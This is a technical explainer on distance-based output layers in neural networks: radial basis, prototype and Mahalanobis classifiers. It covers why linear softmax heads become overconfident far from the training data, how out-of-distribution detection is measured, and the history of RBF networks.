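# Distance-based output layers in neural networks: radial basis, prototype and Mahalanobis classifiers

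## What is a distance-based output layer, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A neural network classifier has two parts. The larger part, the feature extractor, turns an input x, such as an image, into a list of numbers φ(x), called the feature vector. The output layer, or head, uses the feature vector to compute one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the best score. Most classifiers use a linear head, which scores each class by taking a weighted sum of the features and adding a constant, using weights and a constant specific to that class. A distance-based output layer instead gives each class a point in feature space, called its centroid, and bases the class's score on how close φ(x) is to that point.

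People use distance-based output layers for several reasons, including learning from very few examples, getting weights that a person can interpret, and avoiding overconfidence. A network with a linear output layer can give a near-certain prediction for an input unlike anything in its training data. A theorem shows that, for a large class of networks, this must happen if the input is far enough from the training data.

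### Logits, softmax and a one-feature example

In a linear head with weights w_c and constant b_c for class c, the raw score, or logit, is

z_c = w_c · φ(x) + b_c

The softmax rule turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Because of the exponential, a modest gap between the largest logit and the rest is enough to bring the confidence close to 1.

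A linear output layer becomes more confident as an input moves away from the boundary between the classes, even if the input also moves away from the training data. For example, suppose a network has a single feature φ and two classes with logits +2φ and −2φ, so the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + exp(−4φ)). If the training examples of the two classes lie near φ = 1 and φ = −1, a typical member of the positive class gets a confidence of 0.982. An input at φ = 3 gets 0.999994, although it is unlike any training example and lies as far from the centre of the positive class as the centre of the negative class does. The probability of the negative class falls from about one in 56 to about one in 160,000.

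### Why the features keep growing

Whether a real input can reach φ = 3, or φ = 300, depends on the feature extractor. Many extractors use the ReLU activation, max(0, t), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU unit is linear on either side of its switching point, so once we fix which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to one matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the input space therefore splits into finitely many convex polytopes, called linear regions. Within each region, the logits are an affine function Vx + a, where V has one row per class. Convolutions, residual connections and average or max pooling preserve this structure.

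As α grows, the scaled input αx moves outward from the origin along a ray. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the ray cannot leave a region and return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, a single affine map applies. The features equal α·Ax + c and the logits equal α·Vx + a, where the matrices A and V and the vectors c and a are fixed. Both grow linearly with α unless Ax = 0, which happens, for instance, when every unit feeding the features has switched off.

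This argument does not show how far out the last region begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that trained networks become linear almost immediately outside the training data. For an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error, they proved that the slope along a ray converges to a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. In their experiments, which varied depth, width and learning rate, a straight line fitted to a network's predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99.

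### The overconfidence theorem

The result of Hein and colleagues concerns what softmax does with logits that grow like this. Suppose that in no linear region does the matrix V have two identical rows. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

The proof takes a few lines. Follow the ray into its final region and let k be the class whose row v_k has the largest product with x. Because the rows differ, this maximum is unique except on a set of inputs of measure zero, which is where the word "almost" comes from. The gap between the logit of k and that of any other class j is then

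α (v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The first term is positive and grows without limit, while the second stays fixed, so the softmax probability of every other class shrinks to zero. This holds whether or not class k has any connection with what x depicts.

The condition on the rows is weak. Two identical rows would mean that the logits of two classes differ by a constant throughout a region, which Hein and colleagues thought hardly imaginable in a normally trained network whose output is not constant. Even then, only the points in that region would be exempt. Dividing all logits by a "temperature" afterwards, a common way to soften probabilities, does not help either, because it shrinks the gap by a fixed factor and the gap still goes to infinity.

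They also measured how large α has to be in practice by scaling up random noise images until each network became 99.9% confident. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), 28.1 for SVHN (photographed house numbers), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes). Training the networks to be unsure about noise raised the median on three of the datasets, to about 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, and left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100, but the networks still became highly confident every time once the images were scaled up enough.

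### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not directly cover valid images, because pixel values have a fixed range and scaling an image far enough takes it outside that range, but it suggests that networks may be overconfident on valid images too. When Hein and colleagues projected the scaled noise back into the valid range, their standard networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of it. The effect is milder on natural images from the wrong dataset. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on house numbers, which is lower but still high for images that belong to none of its classes.

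Many current networks use smooth activations instead of ReLU. The theorem as stated does not apply to them, but the growth it relies on still seems to occur. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small networks with GELU, an activation common in transformers, to the curve x². Outside the training range, the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew linearly in both directions.

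Normalisation layers are a more serious qualification, because a layer norm rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, which largely cancels the factor α. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that if an infinitely wide regression network has at least one layer norm and is trained to convergence, its expected output stays bounded however far away the input is. Without a layer norm, some training sets make the output grow without limit. The guarantee depends on the training process, since they also showed that some weights fit the data perfectly but produce very large outputs elsewhere, even with a layer norm.

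A bounded logit gap can still be large. In the example above, a gap of 12 was enough for a confidence of 0.999994, so a normalised network escapes the theorem's limit but can still be almost certain of its predictions. Some networks do become less sure. Rocha and colleagues cite work by Kang and others in which networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant prediction, independent of the input, as the inputs became more unusual. The theorem seems best read as a fact about architecture, since nothing in a ReLU network with a linear head ties confidence to closeness to the data. How badly a given network behaves on an unusual photograph has to be tested.

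### Scoring by distance

A distance-based head builds that tie in by construction. Its general form is

s_c(x) = g( d(φ(x), μ_c) )

where μ_c is the centroid of class c, d is some measure of distance, and g is a function that decreases as distance grows. Designs differ in all three ingredients, and most of them belong to one of three families.

Radial basis heads use a kernel score, typically exp(−d²/2σ²), which equals 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the length scale σ. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) built a modern image classifier this way in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. Each class gets a score between 0 and 1, and the scores need not sum to 1, so all of them can be low at once. With centroids at +1 and −1 and σ = 1, the one-feature input at φ = 3 scores 0.135 for the positive class and 0.0003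 for the negative one. A typical positive example scores 1 for the positive class.

Prototype heads convert distances into probabilities that add to one, and train the network through those probabilities. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, averaged the feature vectors of a handful of labelled examples to get each class's centroid, then applied softmax to the negative distances. Other designs learn the centroids as free parameters. In the harmonic loss of Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, the probability of a class is proportional to 1/dⁿ, where d is the distance to the class's centroid and the designer chooses n. They prefer this to a linear head because pushing a softmax probability to 1 requires an infinite logit, so the weights never stop growing, whereas the network can reach a distance of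 zero. Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, tried eight alternatives to Euclidean distance in image classifiers and language models.

The Gaussian, or Mahalanobis, family can leave an already trained network alone. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, passed the training data through a finished classifier, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and scored a new input by

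−(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in units of the data's own spread in each direction.

Some distance-based formulas do not lower confidence far from the data. For example, softmax over squared Euclidean distances is algebraically a linear output layer, as Snell and colleagues pointed out. No formula helps if the feature extractor maps an unfamiliar input onto a centroid, a failure that van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse.

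### Class probabilities and outlier scores

A head may have two distinct jobs: to divide probability among the known classes, and to produce an outlier score, which is high when the input probably belongs to none of them. Such an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data, like a photograph of a car shown to an animal classifier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, describes a detector as an outlier score plus a threshold. The detector rejects inputs that score at or above the threshold, and the classifier must label the rest correctly.

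Distances can be used both to classify an input and to detect outliers. The nearest centroid gives the class, and the distance to it gives the outlier score. Lee and colleagues used their Mahalanobis distances in both ways and found that picking the nearest class mean matched the accuracy of the original softmax head. With a linear head, the usual sign of an outlier is low confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made this baseline standard in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

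Their results show that a classifier's confidence can be useless as a probability for a single input and still rank inputs fairly well. A digit classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high for images that contain no digit. But it usually gave real digits even higher confidence. When a noise image was paired at random with a digit, the noise image had the lower confidence about 90% of the time.

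Ranking inputs by confidence can also fail. Hein and colleagues slightly altered each pixel of noise images to raise the confidence of their CIFAR-10 network. Average confidence on the altered images reached 1.000, and it was higher than on real photographs nearly every time. *CORE* (2026), a paper on outlier detection, notes that the logits of a linear head depend only on the part of the feature vector that lies along the class weights. If an unusual input changes only the rest of the vector, no score computed from the logits can detect it, but a distance in the full feature space might.

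### Measuring a detector

Most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning: draw one OOD input and one ordinary input at random, and the AUROC is the probability that the OOD input has the higher outlier score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey, gives the version with ties, where S⁺ is the score of the OOD input and S⁻ that of the ordinary one:

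AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

If two OOD inputs score 5 and 2, and three ordinary inputs score 1, 3 and 4, the OOD input has the higher score in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. On the altered noise of Hein and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.035, far worse than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value is not evidence that the probabilities themselves are trustworthy.

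A working detector also needs a threshold, and the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) measures its errors at one particular threshold. Recall is the share of positives that the detector correctly identifies, but papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Lee and colleagues count ordinary inputs as positive, so they set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. OpenOOD counts OOD inputs as positive, sets the threshold to catch 95% of them, and reports the share of ordinary inputs rejected by mistake. Lower is better under both conventions, but values from one can't be compared directly with values from the other.

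FPR95 often makes a detector look worse than AUROC does. In tests by Lee and colleagues, softmax confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 89.9%, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 67.5% of the house numbers. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary inputs raises about fifty false alarms for every OOD input.

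## Does scoring by distance always lower confidence far from the data?

No, the effect depends on the rule that turns distances into scores. The most common rule, softmax over negative squared distances, gives exactly the same probabilities as a linear head, so its confidence also climbs towards 1 far from the data. With other rules, confidence settles at a fixed value, moves towards an even split between the classes, or falls to zero.

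All of these results concern distance in feature space, not distance between the inputs themselves.

### Squared distances cancel

Let a head use z_k = −‖φ − μ_k‖² as its logit for class k, where φ is short for φ(x). Expanding the square gives

−‖φ − μ_k‖² = −‖φ‖² + 2μ_k · φ − ‖μ_k‖²

The term −‖φ‖² is the same for every class. After exponentiation it becomes a factor exp(−‖φ‖²) in the numerator of the softmax and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The other two terms form a linear head:

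w_k · φ + b_k, with w_k = 2μ_k and b_k = −‖μ_k‖²

Snell and colleagues gave this derivation but still used squared distances, hypothesizing that the feature extractor can learn all the nonlinearity the task needs. That may well be right for accuracy, but it doesn't address confidence on distant inputs, because the term that cancels is the one that grows fastest as φ moves away. On top of a ReLU feature extractor, the overconfidence theorem applies to this head as it does to any other linear head.

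With centroids at +1 and −1, the weights are +2 and −2 and both constants are −1, which reproduces the one-feature linear head described earlier. A typical positive example at φ = 1 has squared distances of 0 and 4 from the two centroids. At φ = 3 the squared distances are 4 and 16, so the input is further from both centroids, but confidence rises because the gap between the squared distances grows from 4 to 12.

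The loss of information is easier to see with two features. If the centroids are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), an input at (1, t), directly above the positive centroid, has squared distances of t² and t² + 4. The gap is 4 for every t, so the confidence is 0.982 both at the centroid and a thousand units above it. *Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024) proves more generally that a vector of logits can grow in length without any change in confidence.

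The cancellation is not special to Euclidean distance. Snell and colleagues considered a wider family called Bregman divergences. Each comes from a strictly convex function F and measures the height of F above its tangent plane at the centroid:

d(φ, μ_k) = F(φ) − F(μ_k) − (φ − μ_k) · ∇F(μ_k)

Squared Euclidean distance is the Bregman divergence with F(φ) = ‖φ‖². In any Bregman divergence, the only term that isn't linear in φ is F(φ), which is the same for all classes and so cancels in the softmax. Softmax over negative Bregman divergences is therefore a linear head with weights ∇F(μ_k).

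### Gaussian posteriors and normalised kernels

Class probabilities derived from Gaussian densities behave in the same way if the classes share a covariance matrix. Suppose the feature vectors of class c follow a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, and the class makes up a share β_c of the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given φ is a softmax over the logits

−½(φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c) + log β_c

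The quadratic term −½φᵀΣ⁻¹φ doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels. Lee and colleagues showed that the remainder is a linear head with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and constant −½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. The earlier head, a softmax over squared distances, is the special case where the classes are equally common and Σ is half the identity matrix. *Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning* (2022) points out that this softmax follows from Gaussian class densities.

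Dividing kernel scores by their sum removes their main advantage, which is low confidence far from the data. Each score is exp(−d²/2σ²), so the division gives a softmax over −d²/2σ², which is a linear head with weights μ_k/σ². In the one-feature example with σ = 1, both scores are low at φ = 3, but dividing them by their sum gives the positive class a probability of 0.998.

If each class has its own covariance, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) uses this model, known as quadratic discriminant analysis, and argues that training with softmax does not by itself produce features with a shared covariance. The model can still be highly confident far from the data. As φ moves out to a distance t in the direction of a unit vector u, the log density of class c falls roughly as −½t² uᵀΣ_c⁻¹u, so nearly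 all the probability goes to the class with the smallest uᵀΣ_c⁻¹u, whose density contours reach furthest in that direction.

For example, if the positive class has a standard deviation of 1 and the negative class has a standard deviation of 2, with equal shares, the positive class gets a probability of 0.767 at φ = 1 and 0.667 at φ = 3. Beyond φ ≈ 3.6, the negative class is more probable. At φ = 10 it gets all but 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the probability, even though its centroid is farther away. The input is 9 standard deviations from the positive class and 5.5 from the negative class. Both classes fit it very poorly, but the posterior is nearly certain because it depends only on how well they fit relative to each other.

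### What decides the limit

Miller-Golub and colleagues write distance-based probabilities in a general form that covers most of the remaining rules:

p_k = κ(d_k) / Σ_j κ(d_j)

Here d_k is the distance from φ to μ_k, and κ is any positive function that decreases with distance. For example, softmax over negative squared distances uses κ(d) = exp(−d²).

The behaviour far away depends on how steeply log κ falls at large distances. By the triangle inequality, the distances from φ to two centroids can't differ by more than the distance between the centroids:

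|d_j − d_k| ≤ ‖μ_j − μ_k‖

As φ moves away, all the distances grow, but the differences between them stay within these limits. The logit gap between two classes is log κ(d_k) − log κ(d_j), which equals the difference in distance multiplied by the average slope of log κ between d_k and d_j. There are three cases:

- For exp(−d²), the slope has size 2d, which grows without limit. A small difference in distance becomes an enormous logit gap, and the confidence goes to 1 in almost every direction.
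- For exp(−d), the slope is always 1. The logit gap equals the difference in distance, so it stays bounded and the confidence levels off.
- For d⁻ⁿ, the slope has size n/d, which shrinks to zero. All the logit gaps vanish, and each of K classes ends up with a probability of 1/K.

Softmax over kernel scores also belongs to the last case, with κ(d) = exp(exp(−d²/2σ²)). Its slope shrinks much faster than n/d.

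### Unsquared distances level off

Removing the square is a small change to the formula, but it gives a head that is no longer linear. For softmax over −d_k, the triangle inequality puts a ceiling on the probability of class k:

p_k ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−‖μ_j − μ_k‖))

An input at the centroid μ_k reaches this ceiling, so no distant input can get a higher probability for class k than the centroid does, whereas a linear head has no such limit.

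The confidence doesn't have to fall, though. For an input at a large distance t from the origin in the direction u, the distance d_k is approximately t − u · μ_k. The t cancels, and the probabilities converge to a softmax over u · μ_k, which depends on the input's direction but not its distance. In the one-feature example, every input with φ ≥ 1 is exactly 2 units closer to the positive centroid than to the negative one, so its confidence is 0.881 whether it is at the centroid or a million units away. With more classes, the confidence usually declines somewhat. If four centroids lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the confidence is 0.617 at the first of them and levels off at 0.534 far to its right.

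In *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020) saw this pattern in a small network trained on ten classes of points in the plane. With softmax over unsquared distances, confidence was uniform across unbounded regions separated by the decision boundaries. They concluded that the softmax normalisation "undoes the distance constraint".

The ceiling also depends on the scale of the distances. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, chose unsquared distances for their IsoMax loss, partly because squared ones amount to a linear model. They multiply the distances by a constant, typically 10, during training and remove it before using the network. If the constant were kept, the logit gap in the one-feature example would be 20, and every input with φ ≥ 1 would get a confidence of 0.999999998.

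Some heads limit distance before applying softmax. *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (2021), a successor to IsoMax, rescales feature vectors and prototypes to length 1, so they can never be more than 2 apart. Cosine distance likewise ignores the length of φ. In the one-feature example, rescaling would map both φ = 3 and φ = 10 to 1, which is the positive centroid. Such heads can detect an unusual direction but not an unusual length.

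### Inverse powers fall slowly

For the inverse-power rule, used in the harmonic loss, let D be the largest distance between any two centroids. Each d_j is at most d_k + D, which gives

p_k ≤ (1/K)(1 + D/d_k)ⁿ

This tends to 1/K as d_k grows. Once d_k exceeds D, replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a matching lower bound.

Confidence approaches an even split slowly. In the one-feature example with n = 2, the confidence is ½ + φ/(φ² + 1) for positive φ, which gives 0.8 at φ = 3 and 0.599 at φ = 10. It doesn't come within 0.01 of an even split until φ is about 100. Miller-Golub and colleagues proved that multiplying all the features and prototypes by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so "far" means far compared with the spacing of the prototypes.

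A large exponent delays the fall in confidence further. Baek and colleagues suggest choosing n close to the square root of the data's intrinsic dimension, which they approximate in language models by the size of the embedding. An embedding of 784 numbers would give n = 28. In the one-feature example, that exponent gives a confidence of 0.996 at φ = 10 and 0.64 at φ = 100. The one-dimensional example exaggerates the effect, since distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal, and Baek and colleagues chose the exponent to offset this. But the limit of 1/K does little to prevent overconfidence if ordinary feature vectors never get far enough out to approach it.

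### A guarantee for radial basis classifiers

Softmax over kernel scores reaches an even split much sooner. Hein and colleagues proved how soon, for a general radial basis function network with logits

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

The points x_l are the centres, α_kl is the weight of centre l in the logit of class k, and γ corresponds to 1/(2σ²). In the original statement the centres are the training inputs, but the proof works equally well for centroids in feature space, with φ in place of x.

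Let r be the distance from x to the nearest centre. For each pair of classes j and k, add up |α_jl − α_kl| over all the centres, and let A be the largest of these sums. The theorem states that if

r² ≥ (1/γ) log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

then the probability of every class lies within ε of 1/K.

To prove it, start from the gap between two logits. Every centre is at least r away, so no exponential exceeds exp(−γr²), and therefore

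|f_j(x) − f_k(x)| ≤ Σ_l |α_jl − α_kl| exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) ≤ A exp(−γr²)

Rearranging the condition on r shows that the right-hand side is at most log(1 + Kε). Now write the softmax probability as

p_k = 1 / Σ_j exp(f_j − f_k)

The sum has K terms, each between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. If every term takes the smallest value, p_k is (1 + Kε)/K, which is 1/K + ε. If every term takes the largest, p_k is 1/(K(1 + Kε)). This is at least 1/K − ε, because (1 − Kε)(1 + Kε) = 1 − K²ε² is at most 1. So p_k lies between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε.

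For a numerical case, take ten classes with one centroid each, use the plain kernel scores as logits, and set σ = 1, so that γ = ½. The weights of any two classes differ by 1 at two centroids, which makes A equal to 2. For ε = 0.01, the condition is

r² ≥ 2 log(2 / log 1.1) ≈ 6.09

All ten probabilities must therefore lie between 0.09 and 0.11 at any point more than 2.47 length scales from every centroid. The bound is conservative. With two classes and ε = 0.05, the bound gives the same radius, but in the one-feature example the confidence at that distance from the positive centroid is only 0.512, well below the permitted 0.55.

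The guarantee does not cover which inputs a deep feature extractor maps far from the centres. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar result for neural networks as a very important open problem.

### The price of bounded logits

Low confidence far away comes at the cost of low confidence everywhere. An unscaled kernel score lies between 0 and 1, so no logit gap can exceed 1. Even an input exactly at its centroid, with every other class scoring zero, gets a probability of only

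e / (e + K − 1)

When a softmax is applied to scores between 0 and 1, the highest probability it can give is 0.731 for two classes, 0.232 for ten and 0.027 for a hundred. A ten-class network trained through these probabilities can't reduce its average cross-entropy loss, the negative log probability of the correct class, below 1.46, compared with 2.30 for giving every class equal probability. The probabilities can still rank inputs well, but 0.232 is not a usable estimate of the chance that a prediction is right.

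Multiplying the kernel scores by a constant s before softmax raises the ceiling on confidence to eˢ/(eˢ + K − 1), which is 0.99 for ten classes when s = 6.8. The scale also multiplies A, but the guarantee depends only on the logarithm of A. The radius beyond which all ten probabilities lie within 0.01 of 0.1 therefore grows only from 2.47 to 3.15 length scales, and even s = 1,000 extends it only to 4.5. This slow growth matters if training chooses s, because increasing s keeps lowering the loss on examples that the head already classifies correctly. In a linear head, training enlarges the weights for the same reason, which worsens overconfidence outside the data without any limit.

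### Scores that can all be low

A head can avoid the split between classes by not normalising, as van Amersfoort and colleagues do with their kernel scores. Every score then goes to zero as the distances grow. They multiply the feature vector φ by a separate matrix for each class before measuring distance, so a score falls only if the input is still far from that class's centroid after the multiplication.

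Padhy and colleagues get a similar effect from a one-vs-all head, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The score for class k is 2/(1 + exp(d_k)), which is 1 at the class centroid and falls towards 0 as the distance d_k grows. In their two-dimensional experiment with ten classes, this head was most confident near the training data, whereas the softmax version had produced unbounded regions of uniform confidence.

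The table gives the score of the positive class under each rule, with centroids at +1 and −1 and σ = 1 for the kernels.

| Rule | φ = 1 | φ = 3 | φ = 10 | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax over −d² (a linear head) | 0.982 | 0.999994 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 |
| Kernel scores divided by their sum | 0.881 | 0.998 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Gaussian posterior, standard deviations 1 and 2 | 0.767 | 0.667 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0 (other class: 1) |
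| Softmax over −d | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Inverse square, d⁻² over its sum | 1 | 0.8 | 0.599 | 0.5 |
| Softmax over kernel scores | 0.704 | 0.534 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| One-vs-all, 2/(1 + exp(d)) | 1 | 0.238 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Kernel score, not normalised | 1 | 0.135 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |

### Which quantity to keep

To detect distant inputs, a user needs the distance to the nearest centroid, or a score that depends only on that distance, taken before any normalisation over classes. Even the probabilities that tend to 1/K are poor substitutes. Softmax over kernel scores gives an input at φ = 0, halfway between the centroids, a probability of 0.5 by symmetry, and it gives an input at φ = 10 the same probability to three decimal places. The first input is ambiguous between two known classes, while the second resembles neither. The unnormalised kernel scores distinguish them, at 0.607 and 3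 × 10⁻¹⁸.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given the feature vector φ is the class's share of the data times its density at φ, divided by the total density at φ. The total density measures how common such feature vectors are in the training data, and normalisation discards it. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) defines the ideal detector in feature space as one that accepts an input when this density is above a threshold.

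For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and equal class proportions, the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean nearly determines the density. If M is that distance and K is the number of classes, the log density, apart from a constant, lies between −½M² and −½M² + log K. With ten classes, these bounds differ by about 2.3, which hardly matters once M² is in the hundreds. Lee and colleagues could therefore start with a model that has the same class probabilities as a linear head, and still get a different outlier score from a linear head's by keeping the distance and dropping the softmax. If each class has its own covariance, the total density still falls to zero far from the data, even though the class probabilities go to 0 and 1.

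Recent software and surveys also separate these quantities. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses the kernel value as the only uncertainty measure for van Amersfoort and colleagues' method. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes a related method that uses feature density to find unfamiliar inputs and the spread of the softmax probabilities to find ambiguous ones. Storing the distance is safer than storing the kernel score, because the score rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic beyond about 14 length scales.

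The distance is only informative if the centroids lie near the data, and training through normalised probabilities doesn't ensure that. Suppose the centroids (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from the earlier example both move up by 100 units. The term that differs between the classes stays the same, so softmax over squared distances gives every input the same probabilities as before, but typical training examples are now 100 units from their own centroid. Padhy and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with unsquared distances. Each learned centroid was closer to its own class than the other centroids were, but not at the centre of that class. Setting each centroid to the mean of its class's feature vectors after training avoids the problem.

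A score that correctly gives low confidence far from the data can still perform badly. Padhy and colleagues' distance-based one-vs-all head gave better-calibrated probabilities than softmax on corrupted images, but it did poorly on standard measures of OOD detection such as AUROC because misclassified ordinary images scored as low as OOD images. Distance may also add little for catching mistakes on familiar kinds of input. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined softmax confidence with a simple centroid distance and found no improvement in detecting misclassified images. The distance had a rank correlation of about 0.39 with confidence, and the paper suggests that the rest of the distance signal may have been mostly noise for this purpose. It leaves open whether a full Mahalanobis distance would do better.

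## How do radial basis function networks work, and why did linear heads replace them?

A radial basis function (RBF) network measures an input's distance from each of a set of centres, turns each distance into a kernel score, and outputs weighted sums of the scores. Engineers were using such scores to detect inputs unlike the training data in the early 1990s, well before deep learning. LeNet-5, a 1998 digit recogniser, also had a distance-based output layer. Linear heads with softmax replaced these layers because they were easier to train and slightly more accurate. The change also removed a built-in way to reject unfamiliar inputs, a loss that ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

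### Centres, widths and output weights

Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, adapted a method for passing a smooth surface through scattered points. It places a centre at every training input x_j and writes the fitted function as

s(x) = Σ_j w_j g(‖x − x_j‖)

where g is a fixed function of distance, such as the Gaussian exp(−d²/σ²). If s has to match the target value at each of n training inputs, the result is n linear equations in n unknown weights. For a large class of functions g, a theorem by Micchelli guarantees that these equations have exactly one solution, as long as no two inputs coincide.

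An exact fit also reproduces any noise in the targets. Broomhead and Lowe therefore allowed fewer centres than training points and added a constant, so that output k of the network is

s_k(x) = w_0k + Σ_j w_jk g(‖x − m_j‖)

The hidden layer has one unit per centre m_j, and the output layer is linear in the hidden scores. The centres were either spread evenly over the region containing the data or picked from the training inputs, and the width σ was fixed in advance. That leaves only the output weights, and ordinary least squares finds the best ones directly. Lowe's 2015 retrospective, *Radial Basis Function Networks*, contrasts this with other networks of the time, which learned by gradient descent and could get stuck in poor local minima.

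Their main example was exclusive-or, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. No linear function of the inputs can represent it, but two Gaussian units can. With centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and σ = 1, the two hidden scores sum to 1.135 at either centre and to 0.736 at (0, 1) and (1, 0). With a weight of −2.50 on each unit and a constant of 2.84, the output is 0 at the centres and 1 at the other two points.

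Far from both centres, the hidden scores approach zero and the output approaches 2.84, well above the 1 it gives to positive cases. Local hidden units therefore don't guarantee a cautious output, because the linear layer can output any value when no unit responds. The hidden units also don't have to be local. Broomhead and Lowe also used the multiquadric √(c² + d²), which grows with distance, and noted that the resulting surface diverges rapidly outside the data. Lowe calls it a mistake to assume that RBF networks must use Gaussians, which can have poor numerical properties when the centres are densely packed.

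### Training in two stages

Choosing centres at random or on a grid wastes many of them. Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, considered training all the parameters together with labelled data, but preferred a cheaper hybrid. Its first stage uses only the inputs, and its second stage uses the labels:

1. Place the centres with k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning each input to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its inputs. Then set each unit's width from the distances to neighbouring centres, so that neighbouring units overlap.
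2. Hold the centres and widths fixed and fit the output weights by linear least squares.

Saha and Keeler set each unit's width to the distance from its centre to the nearest other centre, and fitted the output weights by gradient descent. A common alternative was to set the width to the root mean square distance to the P nearest centres, where the designer chose P.

The method was fast, partly because only a few units respond to any one input. But clustering places centres where inputs are common, which may not be where the target function changes or two classes meet. Wettschereck and Dietterich note that Moody and Darken themselves reported needing ten times as much training data for their network as for a conventional sigmoid network to do comparably well on the Mackey-Glass time series, a standard forecasting task.

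In principle, local units can represent anything a conventional network can. Park and Sandberg (1991), in *Universal Approximation Using Radial-Basis-Function Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of these units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, given enough units, even if they all have the same width. The theorem doesn't limit how many units are needed or constrain the network's output outside that region.

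### Flagging inputs outside the training range

Since each centre sits among training inputs, the hidden scores indicate whether a new input is near the training data. Kramer, Leonard and Ungar used this to add a warning signal to a network trained by Moody and Darken's method, in a patent first filed in 1991, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*. The simplest signal is the largest hidden score, max_h a_h(x), where a_h(x) is the score of hidden unit h. A value below 0.5 indicates that the network is extrapolating. With their kernel, exp(−d²/σ²), this happens when the input is more than 0.83 widths from every centre.

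The largest score shows whether there is any training data nearby, but not how much. Kramer and colleagues therefore also estimated the density of the data. They gave each unit a density ρ_h, equal to its share of the training examples divided by the volume it covers, and combined these into

ρ(x) = Σ_h a_h(x) ρ_h / (Σ_h a_h(x) + 1 − max_h a_h(x))

Near a centre, the estimate is roughly a weighted average of the densities of the units that respond. Far from all centres, the numerator goes to 0 and the denominator goes to 1, so the estimate goes to 0. If the denominator were only the sum of the scores, as in a normalised classifier, the estimate there would instead approach the density of the nearest unit.

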